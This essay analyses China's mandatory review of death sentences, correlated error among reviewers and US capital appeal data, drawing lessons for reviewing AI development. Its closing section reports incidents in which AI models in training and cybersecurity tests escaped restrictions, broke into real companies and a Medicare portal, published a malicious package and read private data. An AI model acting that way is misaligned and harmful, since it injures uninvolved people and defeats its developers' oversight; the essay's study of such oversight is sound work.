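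The effects of these policies are hard to separate from those of the review. The reform began throughout China on the same day, so no province can serve as a comparison. The court's own records would allow a comparison between types of crime, because before 2007 the court already reviewed corruption cases while the provinces reviewed most murders. If executions for murder then fell much faster than executions for corruption, the review would be a likely cause, but this evidence would not be conclusive because the Party's attitude to corruption was also changing. The policies and the review also reinforced each other, since lower courts have more reason to follow a guideline on suspended sentences if the court that wrote it can reject a sentence that ignores it. The review probably caused a substantial part of the decline, mostly by changing what the lower courts sent up, but nobody outside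 the court can reliably estimate how much.

### How often the court says no

Official disapproval rates exist only for the first two years. The court reported a rate of about 15% for 2007, and the state-run newspaper China Daily gave the same figure for the first half of 2008. The rate had reportedly fallen to about 10% by 2014, though this number is harder to trace.

All the other evidence comes from decisions the courts chose to post on their public database, China Judgments Online. For 2011 to 2016, Amnesty found 701 approvals, 7 cases sent back and 2 cases resentenced, an approval rate of nearly 99%. The two sets Dui Hua examined have much higher disapproval rates.

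| Period | Share disapproved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 15% | Announcement by the court |
| First half of 2008 | 15% | Report in China Daily |
| 2014 | about 10% | Reported figure, basis unclear |
| 2011 to 2016 | 1.3% (9 of 710) | Online decisions found by Amnesty |
| 2015 to 2019 | about 10% | 261 online decisions examined by Dui Hua |
| 2022 to 2023 | 17% (16 of 93) | One batch posted in February 2024 |

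This table is not a reliable history of the court's behaviour, because the rates depend on which decisions the court posts. Suppose the court always disapproves 10% of sentences. Outsiders will see a disapproval rate of about 1% if it posts disapprovals a tenth as often as approvals, and about 18% if it posts them twice as often as approvals. Amnesty's figure and Dui Hua's latest one could therefore both come from a court whose actual disapproval rate never changed.

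There are reasons to expect biases of this size. A court might withhold a disapproval simply because the case is still open. The database is also far from complete. Amnesty International found news reports of at least 931 people executed between 2014 and 2016, and only 85 of them were in the database. The courts took the review decisions offline in 2021 and restored them in 2022. Before the 2024 batch, Dui Hua knew of only four disapprovals from 2018 to 2021. The 16 in that batch appeared together a month after the United Nations examined China's human rights record, and Dui Hua suspects the court wanted to look careful. The batch included no Uyghurs and gave no information about foreigners, although China executed a South Korean for drug trafficking in 2023.

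The government is unlikely to fix this, because anyone with a complete set of decisions could count the executions. Smith found that the same worry had held back unrelated reforms. One judge told him that there had been talk of a database of lawyers for the review, but that releasing their fees would also reveal the number of executions. Secrecy makes the review hard to evaluate and may have made it worse by delaying access to free lawyers.

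A larger sample does not solve the problem, but it can answer different questions. Xiong, Liu and Liang (2022), in *Death Sentence Review by the Supreme People's Court in China*, analysed 650 published decisions. Disapprovals tended to involve domestic violence, remorse, forgiveness by the victim's family or crimes that were not especially heinous. Approvals tended to involve several victims, weapons, brutality, leadership of a gang or large quantities of drugs. Yet some approved cases looked much like the disapproved ones, including those of people who had killed one person in a domestic dispute, had no criminal record or had merely carried drugs for others. This finding is more reliable than any of the disapproval rates, because approving a sentence that the court's own guidelines advise against is evidence of inconsistency, however the decision came to be online.

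### Why the court says no

Dui Hua gives reasons for the 16 disapprovals, and none of them is doubt that the defendant committed the crime. Of the seven defendants convicted of murder, five had compensated the victim's family, received its forgiveness, or both. Another was the man who killed his neighbour in a dispute, and the last had played a secondary part in a killing. Of the nine drug offenders, seven were accessories, and the other two had surrendered and expressed remorse. The court itself changed three of the sentences to suspended death sentences and one to life imprisonment, and sent the other 12 cases back for retrial.

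By the standard of Chinese law, these decisions corrected false approvals, but they provide little evidence about whether a further review catches factual mistakes. In 2008, however, one of the court's judges mentioned a lack of evidence as a common ground for disapproval, along with "inappropriate" sentences. The court may have found more cases with weak evidence in those early years, or it may now prefer not to publish them.

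Gao (2017), in *On the Principle of Full Review*, argues that the change is real. Gao, a law lecturer at Nankai University, finds that the Supreme People's Court now disapproves a smaller share of death sentences, and that its reasons increasingly concern the use of the death penalty rather than the quality of the case. He attributes this to stricter rules of evidence and the involvement of prosecutors and defence lawyers. He argues that re-examining every aspect of every case overloads the court, exposes it to political risk and shifts the centre of the criminal process from the trial to the last stage. He wants the court to concentrate on key points instead.

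If the court chose those points based on what the parties dispute, it would run the same risk as when it uses video for undisputed cases. Nie's lawyer, for example, did not contest his guilt. In a better version of Gao's idea, the court would always review a short list of matters that have led to wrongful convictions, such as how the police obtained a confession, and would limit the rest of its review.

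The Supreme People's Court sometimes refuses to approve a death sentence when the facts are in doubt. A court in Fujian province twice sentenced Nian Bin to death for poisoning. As USALI records, the provincial high court sent the case back once for insufficient evidence, but in April 2010 it upheld the second death sentence and sent it to the Supreme People's Court for review. The Supreme People's Court refused to approve it, and in 2014 the high court acquitted him. Under the old delegation, the provincial high court's judgment could have been enough to execute him.

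A disapproval does not always save the defendant. Wang Shujin, the man who had confessed to the murder in Nie's case, was also facing execution for other crimes. In November 2020 the Supreme People's Court sent his case back because of new evidence. The trial court sentenced him to death again, the high court upheld the sentence in December, and the Supreme People's Court then approved it. The authorities executed him on 2 February 2021. His case would count once as a disapproval in a table of outcomes, although the disapproval delayed his execution by only about three months.

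### The longer wait

Reviews seem to have become much slower. Dui Hua found an average of 190 days between the last court judgment and the result of the review in decisions from 2015 to 2019, and 461 days in the 2022 and 2023 batch. The shortest review went from 20 days in the earlier batch to 93 in the later one, where the longest took almost three years. That case involved five men who had made hundreds of kilograms of methamphetamine, and the court approved three of the sentences and disapproved two.

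The longer review times may have causes other than more careful judging. Files may have spent some of that time in a queue, and the pandemic must have made it harder for judges to visit prisoners. The court may also have picked slow cases for publication, if it wanted to look deliberate. Longer reviews in the batch were more likely to end in disapproval, but doubtful cases probably take longer because they are doubtful, so this doesn't show that extra time produces better decisions.

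Free legal aid for the review began in 2022 but does not seem to be the cause. In the batch, 54 of the 93 defendants had a lawyer, 40 of them through legal aid. Dui Hua found no clear sign that lawyers lengthened the review or changed its outcome, but with only 16 disapprovals, even a fairly large benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### What a falling disapproval rate might mean

If the disapproval rate did fall after 2008, the lower courts may have improved. Smith leans towards this explanation. He suggests that early disapprovals and requests for evidence taught the lower courts what the Supreme People's Court would accept, so open disagreements became less necessary. The shift Gao describes, from weak evidence to questions of sentencing, fits this explanation well. If trial courts had learned to send up only solid cases, the remaining disagreements would be about punishment.

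Another possible explanation is that the court now rubber-stamps the cases it receives. The judges' brief interviews with prisoners are consistent with this, but their many requests for evidence in 2013 are not. Those requests, made six years into the reform, also make it doubtful that the lower courts had become as good as the approval rate suggests.

Those requests may themselves have lowered the disapproval rate. If a file has a gap, the court can refuse to approve the sentence, or it can ask the police and prosecutors to fill the gap and then approve the sentence. The second option counts as an approval even though the review found a problem. That is good if the missing evidence exists and is sound, but the worry is that investigators who know which piece is missing and how much depends on it have a strong motive to supply it.

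The possibility that the rejection rate never really declined is the hardest to dismiss, because nearly all the evidence after 2008 comes from selective publication. Perhaps the best guess is that the rate fell somewhat from 15%, partly because the lower courts adapted, but never close to the 1% in Amnesty's data. Smith's interviewees also thought the true rate was higher than Amnesty's figure, though they agreed that the court approves the great majority of sentences.

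A source told Smith that the court knew of no case in which it had approved a death sentence by mistake, but that one would inevitably turn up. This is only mildly reassuring, because wrongful executions can take many years to come to light. The authorities admitted their error 16 years after Teng's execution, 18 years after Huugjilt's and 21 years after Nie's. All three admissions depended on luck, either because the supposed victim was alive or because another man confessed. Some mistakes from the first years of the reform could be coming out about now, if officials allow it.

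### Control of the lower courts

Smith doubts that the main purpose of the reform was to prevent wrongful executions or reduce their number. He points out that errors had been common for decades, yet the press exposed a series of them only around 2005, when the central government had begun to encourage reporting on local abuses. He argues that China's leaders wanted to regain control over local officials, who had gained a lot of freedom during rapid growth. Reviewing death sentences lets Beijing check the work of the police, prosecutors and courts together. This resembles the practice of the Qing emperors, whose officials reviewed the death sentence of one man, Yu Yingxuan, 20 times over two decades.

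Smith's best evidence is which of Xiao Yang's reforms succeeded. As president of the Supreme People's Court, Xiao pushed for central review, more professional judges, less corruption and greater judicial independence. The first three gave the leadership more control over its officials and survived under his hardline successor. The push for independence, which would have reduced that control, failed. Smith also mentions Liu Yong, a gang leader whose death sentence an appeal court had suspended, apparently because of corruption. The Supreme People's Court retried him itself and ordered his immediate execution. This was several years before the reform, but it shows that the court's supervision of lower courts could lead to an execution as well as prevent one.

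The argument is persuasive, but it infers a motive from only a handful of reforms. Minas offers a somewhat different explanation, that fairer procedure was meant to strengthen public confidence in the Party, and leaders could easily have had both motives. Motive still matters because it affects which errors a reviewer looks for. A review designed to supervise local officials should be good at finding those who ignore instructions, but less good at finding mistakes that follow from the instructions themselves, as in the strike hard campaigns. A government reviewer of AI might likewise stop a company that defied official policy but approve a dangerous project that the government had asked for.

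Smith also argues that the reform made capital punishment harder to abolish. The review is useful to Beijing only if lower courts keep sending it cases. He estimates that each intermediate court now submits at least a handful a year, which is probably enough for spot checks, but far fewer would not be. The Supreme People's Court could review life sentences instead, but he thinks this unlikely because much of China's penal system, including the suspended death sentence, depends on the threat of execution. Minas adds that wrongful executions are among the strongest arguments against the death penalty, so a review that prevents them, or is believed to, may protect the practice.

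This is a drawback for anyone who wants abolition, but it is easy to exaggerate. Minas found little support for abolition among Chinese officials, academics or the public at the time of the reform. If China was not going to abolish the death penalty soon anyway, the review may have spared thousands of people without delaying abolition much.

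## When a second review lowers the rate of error

After two courts have approved a death sentence, a third may catch far fewer of their mistakes than its general accuracy suggests. There is too little Chinese data to test this, but researchers have used American courts' published decisions in death penalty cases to count the errors found at successive stages of review.

### The chance that both reviewers miss

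Suppose the first reviewer misses a share a₁ of bad cases, and the second would miss a share a₂ if it examined all of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is a₁ × a₂. With miss rates of 20% each, 4% of bad cases get past both.

In practice some cases are difficult for everyone, so two reviewers tend to make the same mistake on the same case. This is correlated error. To measure it, give each reviewer a score of 1 for every bad case it misses and 0 for every one it catches. The first reviewer's average score is a₁, with a variance of a₁(1 − a₁), and likewise for the second. If you multiply the two scores for each case, the product is 1 only when both reviewers miss, so its average is the chance that both miss. The correlation r is the amount by which this average exceeds a₁ × a₂, divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together. Rearranging gives

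chance that both miss = a₁a₂ + r × √(a₁(1 − a₁) × a₂(1 − a₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad cases and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of bad cases. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%, three times as many. The second reviewer then misses 60% of the bad cases that the first one missed, compared with 20% of bad cases in general. An experiment that plants dangerous abilities in AI models would therefore be most informative about a second review if it used abilities that the developer's own tests had failed to find.

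Estimating r for real courts is hard because it requires knowing which convictions both courts got wrong. But r is probably high when both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Nie Shubin's file contained no record of a beating, so another judge reading it would not have learned of one either. A less accurate reviewer with its own sources of evidence can be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 20% of bad cases and the second independently misses 30%, only 6% get past both.

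### When the first reviewer relaxes

The formula treats the miss rates as fixed, but people may take less care over a decision that somebody else will check. If the first reviewer becomes less careful and misses 40% of bad cases, and r stays at 0.5, both reviewers miss about 18%. One careful reviewer would have missed 20%, so adding the second review barely reduces the error rate.

The 18% figure is somewhat pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that the cases the first reviewer starts to miss are disproportionately ones the second misses too. If the first reviewer instead becomes careless at random, the figure is 14%. Out of 100 bad cases, the first reviewer now misses 20 that it used to catch, and the second catches 18 of those, so the number that get past both rises from 12 to 14.

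Theory does not settle whether a second review makes the first reviewer less careful. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal makes judges decide better because they want to avoid appeals. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) presents a model in which appeals let even unbiased judges put less effort into getting cases right. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) shows that either can happen, depending on what the judge cares about.

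The core of their model is simple. Let L be how much an uncorrected mistake bothers the judge, z how much a reversal bothers the judge, and q the chance that an appeal corrects the mistake. Without appeals, a mistake costs the judge L. With appeals, it costs (1 − q) × L + q × z, which is larger than L only if z is larger than L. Take a judge with L = 10 and an appeal court that corrects 80% of mistakes. If z is 4, the cost of a mistake falls from 10 to 5.2, and the judge has less reason to be careful. If z is 15, it rises to 14. So a conscientious judge who doesn't mind being overruled may relax, while one who worries about reputation will probably take more care. (The full model also allows for the effect of court errors on crime, which complicates the result.)

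In China, the fear of reversal seems to have mattered more than the reversals themselves, since the lower courts sent up fewer death sentences after 2007, although sentencing policy was changing too. An AI developer would also have a lot to lose from a refusal. It might make its models safer, but it might also work on passing the review without making them safer. It could also become less careful if an approval protected it from blame later.

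An American case shows how two reviewers can each leave the decision to the other. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), a prosecutor played down the jury's responsibility by telling jurors that a higher court would automatically review a death sentence. But that court presumed that the jury's verdict was correct. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the sentence, holding that a death sentence cannot rest on a jury's mistaken belief that responsibility for the decision lies elsewhere. The same problem would arise if an AI developer counted on a reviewer to find any flaws in its models while the reviewer gave the developer's own safety assessment the benefit of the doubt.

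### When the benefit exceeds the cost

Even an accurate review can do more harm than good if it rarely sees a bad case. Say that a step is worth 10 if it is safe and −200 if it is catastrophic. The review misses 20% of bad steps, refuses 10% of good ones and costs 1 in delay. If 5% of steps are catastrophic, then without review the average step is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5

and with review it is worth

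0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 200 − 1 = 5.55

But if only 0.1% of steps are catastrophic, review lowers the average value from 9.79 to 7.95. Delaying every step and rejecting a tenth of the good ones loses more value than preventing the rare catastrophes saves.

On these figures, review becomes worthwhile when about 1.2% of steps are catastrophic. Above roughly 16%, banning such steps would be better, because review would let too many bad ones through. The 20% miss rate must refer to bad steps that the developer has already failed to stop. If correlated error raises it to 60%, as in the earlier example, the value with review at a 5% risk falls from 5.55 to 1.55.

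A loss of only 20 times the gain is very small for a catastrophe. If the loss is 20,000 instead of 200, review is worthwhile once the risk reaches about 1 in 8,000, but a ban is better once it reaches 1 in 500. So when the harm is extreme, an imperfect review can be worthwhile even at very low risks, but it cannot make a fairly risky step acceptable.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies the same trade-off for organisations that choose projects. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one decision maker can approve it. Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. The paper also considers committees, which approve a project if it receives a set number of votes. The table applies the paper's formulas to reviewers who each miss 20% of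 bad steps and refuse 10% of good ones, and whose mistakes are independent.

| Approval needed from | Bad steps let through | Good steps refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two | 36% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Deciding by majority vote among three reviewers produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single reviewer. This is an argument for the three-judge panel in Beijing, provided all three judges actually examine the evidence.

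Sah and Stiglitz decide whether a second approval is worth requiring by looking at the projects on which the two reviewers would disagree. Before counting its cost, the second approval helps if those projects lose money on average and does harm if they are worth accepting. In the example with a 5% risk, a second review would avoid an expected loss of 1.6 and give up an expected gain of about 0.86, for a net benefit of about 0.75 per step. The loss from the extra delay would be about 0.87, so a second review of the same quality is not quite worth having. It would easily be worth having if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

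Sah and Stiglitz also show that enough reviewers, in the right combination of hierarchies and polyarchies, could screen projects perfectly, even if each reviewer was only slightly better than chance. Only cost prevents this in their model, but the model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of bad steps, and half of those are undetectable by any reviewer. Two reviewers would then miss about 11%, three would miss just over 10%, and adding more could never bring the figure below 10%. If reviewers share a blind spot, money is better spent on new kinds of evidence than on another layer of approval.

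### Waiting before an irreversible step

A review also takes time, which can be an advantage before an irreversible step. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value the chance to learn more before committing. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument using the example of wild land that somebody wants to develop. Developing it now brings an immediate benefit, but the long-term effect may be good or bad. A developer who waits gives up the immediate benefit but can leave the land alone if the news is bad. Waiting is better if the expected loss it avoids is larger than the benefit it gives up.

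Assume that a delay carries a penalty of 1 but reveals for certain whether a step is safe. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, the step is worth 8.5 after the delay and −0.5 without it. With a 0.1% risk, the delay lowers the value from 9.79 to 8.99. The delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.5%. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the ability to learn never has a negative value, but that acting at once can still be right. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits, and a decision maker who ignores the chance to learn will act too quickly.

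The argument depends on a chance to gather new information, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists as a necessary condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Leaving a file in a queue for a year meets that condition only if somebody is investigating or new evidence is likely to appear. In the wrongful executions of Teng Xingshan, Nie Shubin and Huugjilt, the decisive evidence emerged four, ten and nine years after the executions. A review lasting about a year, like the recent ones in Beijing, would have ended long before then, so its judges would have had to find the mistakes in other ways.

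Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. This strengthens the case for taking some action, but not necessarily for developing the whole field, since a few wells may be enough. A developer can similarly learn about a model by running it on its own computers for a small group of users before publishing the weights. Capital punishment has no such intermediate stage, and an execution reveals nothing about guilt that the court could not have learned by waiting.

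### Letting the parties choose

Most appeals happen because someone requests them. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that this is efficient because people who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake. If people with a genuine grievance are more likely to appeal, the higher court can concentrate on the cases most likely to contain errors. This may reduce mistakes with fewer resources than trying to make every trial more accurate.

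If only the victims of mistakes appealed, the higher court could reverse every decision it received without reading the file. But Shavell points out that if it did, every loser would appeal, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of a mistake. His model therefore has the court judge each case on what happened at trial. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption, and Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1996) defended it. Under mandatory review, a case's arrival is no sign of a mistake, because the court receives every case whether or not anyone thinks it went wrong.

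Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, gives an example in which an appeal costs $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. A full appeal is then worth its cost only if the chance of reversal is above 40%. The court can also take a preliminary look for $20,000, which reveals whether the chance is 10% or 90%. The preliminary look is the best option when the initial chance is between about 23% and 69%. Below that range the case should end, and above it the court should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell would let the loser choose between the two procedures, since the loser knows the case best.

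He does not claim that the loser's interests match society's. People who appeal do not pay the court's costs or their opponent's, so they appeal too often, and about three-quarters of American appeals fail. They may also care little about benefits to others, such as a clearer rule for future cases.

The example changes a lot when a life is at stake. If a reversal is worth $10 million, a full appeal is worthwhile at a 1% chance of success. Most death sentences probably have a higher chance than that, so sorting them by who chooses to appeal gains little, and missing a justified appeal would be a very large loss. This is the best economic argument for mandatory review, and it applies to any irreversible step where the potential harm is large enough and the chance of error is not too small.

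Relying on the parties to appeal fails if the person who could do so gives up, perhaps from despair or, as the Beijing lawyer Che Xingyi alleged, because of threats. It also fails if they don't know what went wrong. In *A Broken System* (2000), Liebman, Fagan and West studied American death sentences from 1973 to 1995. In one set of reversals, 37% were due to extremely poor work by the defence lawyer, and at least another 16% to prosecutors hiding evidence that favoured the defendant. An innocent defendant knows that the verdict is wrong, but may not know that such evidence exists.

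A more basic failure occurs when the people at risk are not parties. American prosecutors, for example, cannot appeal an acquittal, so nobody can correct a wrongful one on behalf of the guilty person's future victims. If a developer's safety team wrongly approves a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people the model might harm have no right to. A right of appeal would produce challenges to refusals but almost none to approvals, which is backwards if wrongly approving a model is more dangerous than wrongly refusing one. Reviewing approvals would require either giving somebody outside the company the power to start a review or making review automatic.

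In California, death sentences go straight to the state supreme court for automatic review, which adds heavily to its workload. SCOCAblog's *Appellate rules of thumb* covers 958 of the court's decisions from 2010 to 2022. Capital appeals made up about a quarter of the court's work, and in 2008 its chief justice worried that it would become "solely a death penalty court". The court upheld the judgment in 81% of these appeals, compared with 51% of other criminal cases and 53% of civil cases, most of which it had chosen to hear. Choosing cases therefore seems to bring in more that need correcting, although a court may also choose cases because it wants to clarify the law.

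### Errors in American capital cases

When the US Supreme Court allowed the death penalty to resume in 1976, the new state laws included automatic appeals to protect against arbitrary sentences. Liebman and colleagues report that nearly all states require an appeal of every death sentence, usually to the state's highest court. Later reviews happen only if the prisoner seeks them. The prisoner can bring new claims in state post-conviction proceedings, and can then petition a federal court for habeas corpus, a review of whether the imprisonment or sentence violates federal law.

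Liebman and colleagues counted how often courts at these stages overturned a death sentence for "serious error", meaning error grave enough to undermine the result or otherwise harm the defendant. State courts overturned 1,885 of the 4,578 sentences they reviewed on direct appeal, or 41%. State post-conviction courts overturned at least 10% of the rest, and federal courts overturned 237 of the 599 that reached them, or 40%. At these rates, courts would overturn 41 of every 100 death sentences on direct appeal, 6 in state post-conviction review and 21 in federal court, which add up to the study's best-known figure, an error rate of 68%.

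These figures fit the idea of correlated error well. Of the 68 flawed sentences, the direct appeal missed 27, or 40%. The state post-conviction courts then missed 21 of those 27, or 78%, before the federal courts caught them. Reviewers with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would again have missed only about 40%. The state judges had much in common. Nearly all owed their jobs to voters, whereas federal judges are appointed, and many had passed the original sentence themselves.

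But the comparison is imperfect. The 10% is a minimum, because the researchers could not find every post-conviction reversal, and the courts at each stage consider somewhat different claims. Federal judges may also have judged the same facts more strictly. The comparison is still useful evidence that a reviewer from outside the system can find many errors that two reviews within it missed.

The automatic direct appeal produced 80% of all reversals. The other 20%, or 485 cases, came from proceedings that prisoners had to bring themselves, usually after the automatic review had found nothing wrong. The Marshall Project's *How The Death Penalty At 50 Is Far More Broken Than We Knew* (2026) describes how specialist defence lawyers went through old transcripts and sent out investigators, who found, for example, that some trial lawyers had slept in court. So an automatic review works better if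 it comes with someone who has the time and motive to look for new evidence, a role the AI proposals would need to create.

### Disputes about the 68%

In *Another Recount* (2001), the political scientists Barry Latzer and James Cauthen argue that the error rate should be 52%, because the original study divided the reversals at each stage by the cases that courts had actually reviewed there rather than by all the cases available for review. The original study's own totals also give 52%, with 2,370 reversals among the 4,578 sentences that had at least one review. Those reversals are 41% of the 5,760 death sentences that trial courts passed in those years.

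Much of the disagreement is about unfinished cases. Liebman and colleagues in effect assume that sentences still waiting for a later stage of review will be overturned at the same rate as those that have been through it. Latzer and Cauthen count them as having survived so far. Their 52% is therefore likely to be too low as a forecast of how many sentences will eventually be overturned, and Liebman and colleagues' 68% could be too high if weak cases reached the federal courts sooner. Either figure is very large when comparing mandatory review with no review.

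Latzer and Cauthen also object that appeal courts mostly disagree with trial courts about punishment, not guilt. In *Capital Appeals Revisited* (2000), they find that courts set aside only about 27% of capital convictions and that most of those defendants are later convicted again. They conclude that trial courts are reasonably good at deciding guilt. Liebman and colleagues answered in *Death is the Whole Ball Game* that once a court overturns a death sentence, the case is no longer capital, so the death penalty system has failed in its main purpose.

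Reversals of the sentence alone should not count when measuring how often the police catch the wrong person. But the irreversible step is the execution, so a review that stops an unlawful one has prevented a false approval even if the defendant is guilty. In a later count of 8,466 death sentences from 1973 to 2013, summarised by Nessuno tocchi Caino (2015), courts overturned only the sentence in 1,781 cases and the conviction in 890. In another 523, they struck down the law behind the sentence, which is little evidence of how accurate the trial was. The 16 published disapprovals in Beijing were also about punishment.

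Reversal rates also depend on how strict the reviewer is. Virginia's reversal rate was less than a quarter of the national average, and the state carried out a much larger share of its death sentences than any other. Liebman and colleagues could not tell whether Virginia's trials were better or its courts were more tolerant of error. A low refusal rate from a reviewer of AI deployments would be just as hard to interpret.

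All this review is slow. Executions in the original study came an average of nine years after sentencing. According to The Marshall Project, people executed in 2025 had waited almost 27 years, even though lawmakers had repeatedly tried to shorten appeals.

### How many are innocent

Legal error is much more common than innocence. Liebman and colleagues looked at what happened after 301 reversals in state post-conviction proceedings. In 82% of the cases the defendant ended up with a lesser sentence or none, and in 7% the defendant was found not guilty of the capital crime. But these figures leave out innocent people whose sentences no court overturned.

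Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, tried to estimate how many people sentenced to death are innocent, including those never exonerated. Of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, officials had exonerated 117, or 1.6%. That understates the number of innocent people, because some cases were still recent and most people eventually leave death row. Once a court reduces a sentence to life imprisonment, lawyers and judges give the case much less attention, and Gross and colleagues found that the rate of exoneration falls to about an eighth of its previous level.

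They therefore asked how many people the authorities would have exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that allows for patients who leave a study early. They measured time to exoneration, and counted people as leaving the study if they were executed, had their sentences reduced, died of another cause or reached the end of the period. The estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

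The method normally assumes that people who leave death row would have had the same chance of exoneration as those who remain. Gross and colleagues doubt this. They expect fewer innocent people among those executed, because scrutiny increases as the execution date approaches, and more among those resentenced, because judges with doubts about guilt often reduce the punishment. If the executed group had no chance of exoneration and the resentenced group had twice the average chance, the estimate would be 4.4%. If the resentenced group had only the average chance, the same formula would give about 3.3%. The estimate is therefore moderately sensitive to an assumption that nobody can check directly.

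Another criticism is that some of the exonerated may be guilty. Dudley Sharp, an independent researcher and former opponent of the death penalty, argues in *The 4.1% "Innocent" on Death Row* that the study relies on a misleading list from the Death Penalty Information Center, which he describes as an anti-death-penalty organisation. Gross and colleagues calculate that the estimate falls to 3.7% if 10% of the exonerated were guilty, and to 3.3% if 20% were. The effect is proportional, so if half were guilty, the estimate would still be about 2%. But the method counts innocent people as guilty if they spent more than two decades on death row without being exonerated, so the true figure could be higher than 4.1%.

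If 4% of the people executed were innocent, the United States would have killed more than 50 innocent people since 1977. Gross and colleagues think the real number is lower, because courts try harder to avoid executing an innocent person than to free one from prison, though they think it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed by the time of their study were innocent. If they are right, repeated review keeps many innocent people from being executed. But most of them are resentenced to life in prison, and after that hardly anyone looks at their cases again.

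## Which steps in AI development cannot be undone

An execution ends the chance to correct a mistake at a single moment, but an AI developer can lose the ability to undo something at several points, sometimes without noticing. This usually happens because a copy of the weights has left the developer's own computers or the model has affected something outside them.

### Training

A training run changes numbers on machines that the developer controls. As long as nobody else has copied the weights, the developer can remove the risk to other people at any time by stopping the run and deleting every copy. The money is lost and the staff still know how to build the model again, but nobody outside the company is worse off.

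This is clearest for pre-training, in which the model only learns to predict text. In later training, developers often let a model run code and use other tools, so it can affect the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June 2026 in which research models got around their restrictions and reached the internet. In July, during cybersecurity tests, one of these models led a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the model's weights and delayed some of its largest training runs, but it could not undo the break-in.

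Even if training is mostly reversible, the risk of theft is a reason to review it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and deleting the original won't stop them. Once a copy has left the developer's systems, it is too late to prevent this, and the developer may not find out for months. In the July incident, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company has since tightened access to model weights. A reviewer could check security before the training run starts, when there is nothing to steal yet.

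Internal use is another reason to review a model before training, since it can begin before training is finished. The developer also has more money at stake if the review comes later. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and will earn $600 million. If a reviewer refuses the project before training, the developer loses an expected profit of $100 million. After training, the $500 million is already spent, so a refusal loses the developer the whole $600 million in revenue. It then has six times as much to gain by fighting the decision or playing down bad test results.

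An early reviewer cannot test the model, because it does not exist yet, and would have to rely on forecasts of its abilities, which could easily be wrong. This favours a fairly light review before training, covering security and the testing plans, with any judgement of the model itself left until later.

### Testing a model that can act

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. They often switch off its usual safeguards to see what the model itself can do. In an assessment from September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which such tests went wrong. In each, a Claude model had to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the machines were online.

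Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its fictional target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised the website was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked the company in four runs, downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details to the model, which used them to enter its owner's live database.

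The other two models could no longer reach their targets. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it recognised the company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test kept the session open. It eventually got into an outside system and read one person's private information.

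The victims could repair some of this damage by changing their passwords, and the company that lost a user account may have had a backup. But once someone has read a stranger's data, nobody can undo that. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package within about an hour, after the 15 systems had already run it.

Anyone watching Mythos 5 would have had plenty of time to prevent the harm. It reached the internet about 30 actions into its session, settled on its plan by about action 70 and published the package only at around action 1,400. But Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and notified the affected organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not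 noticed anything. Anthropic did not find the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, until August.

The harm was modest, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it sounds, because when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If it tends to make the same choice each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

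OpenAI's agents did similar things. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents released in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Services Australia took another day and a half to notice the email.

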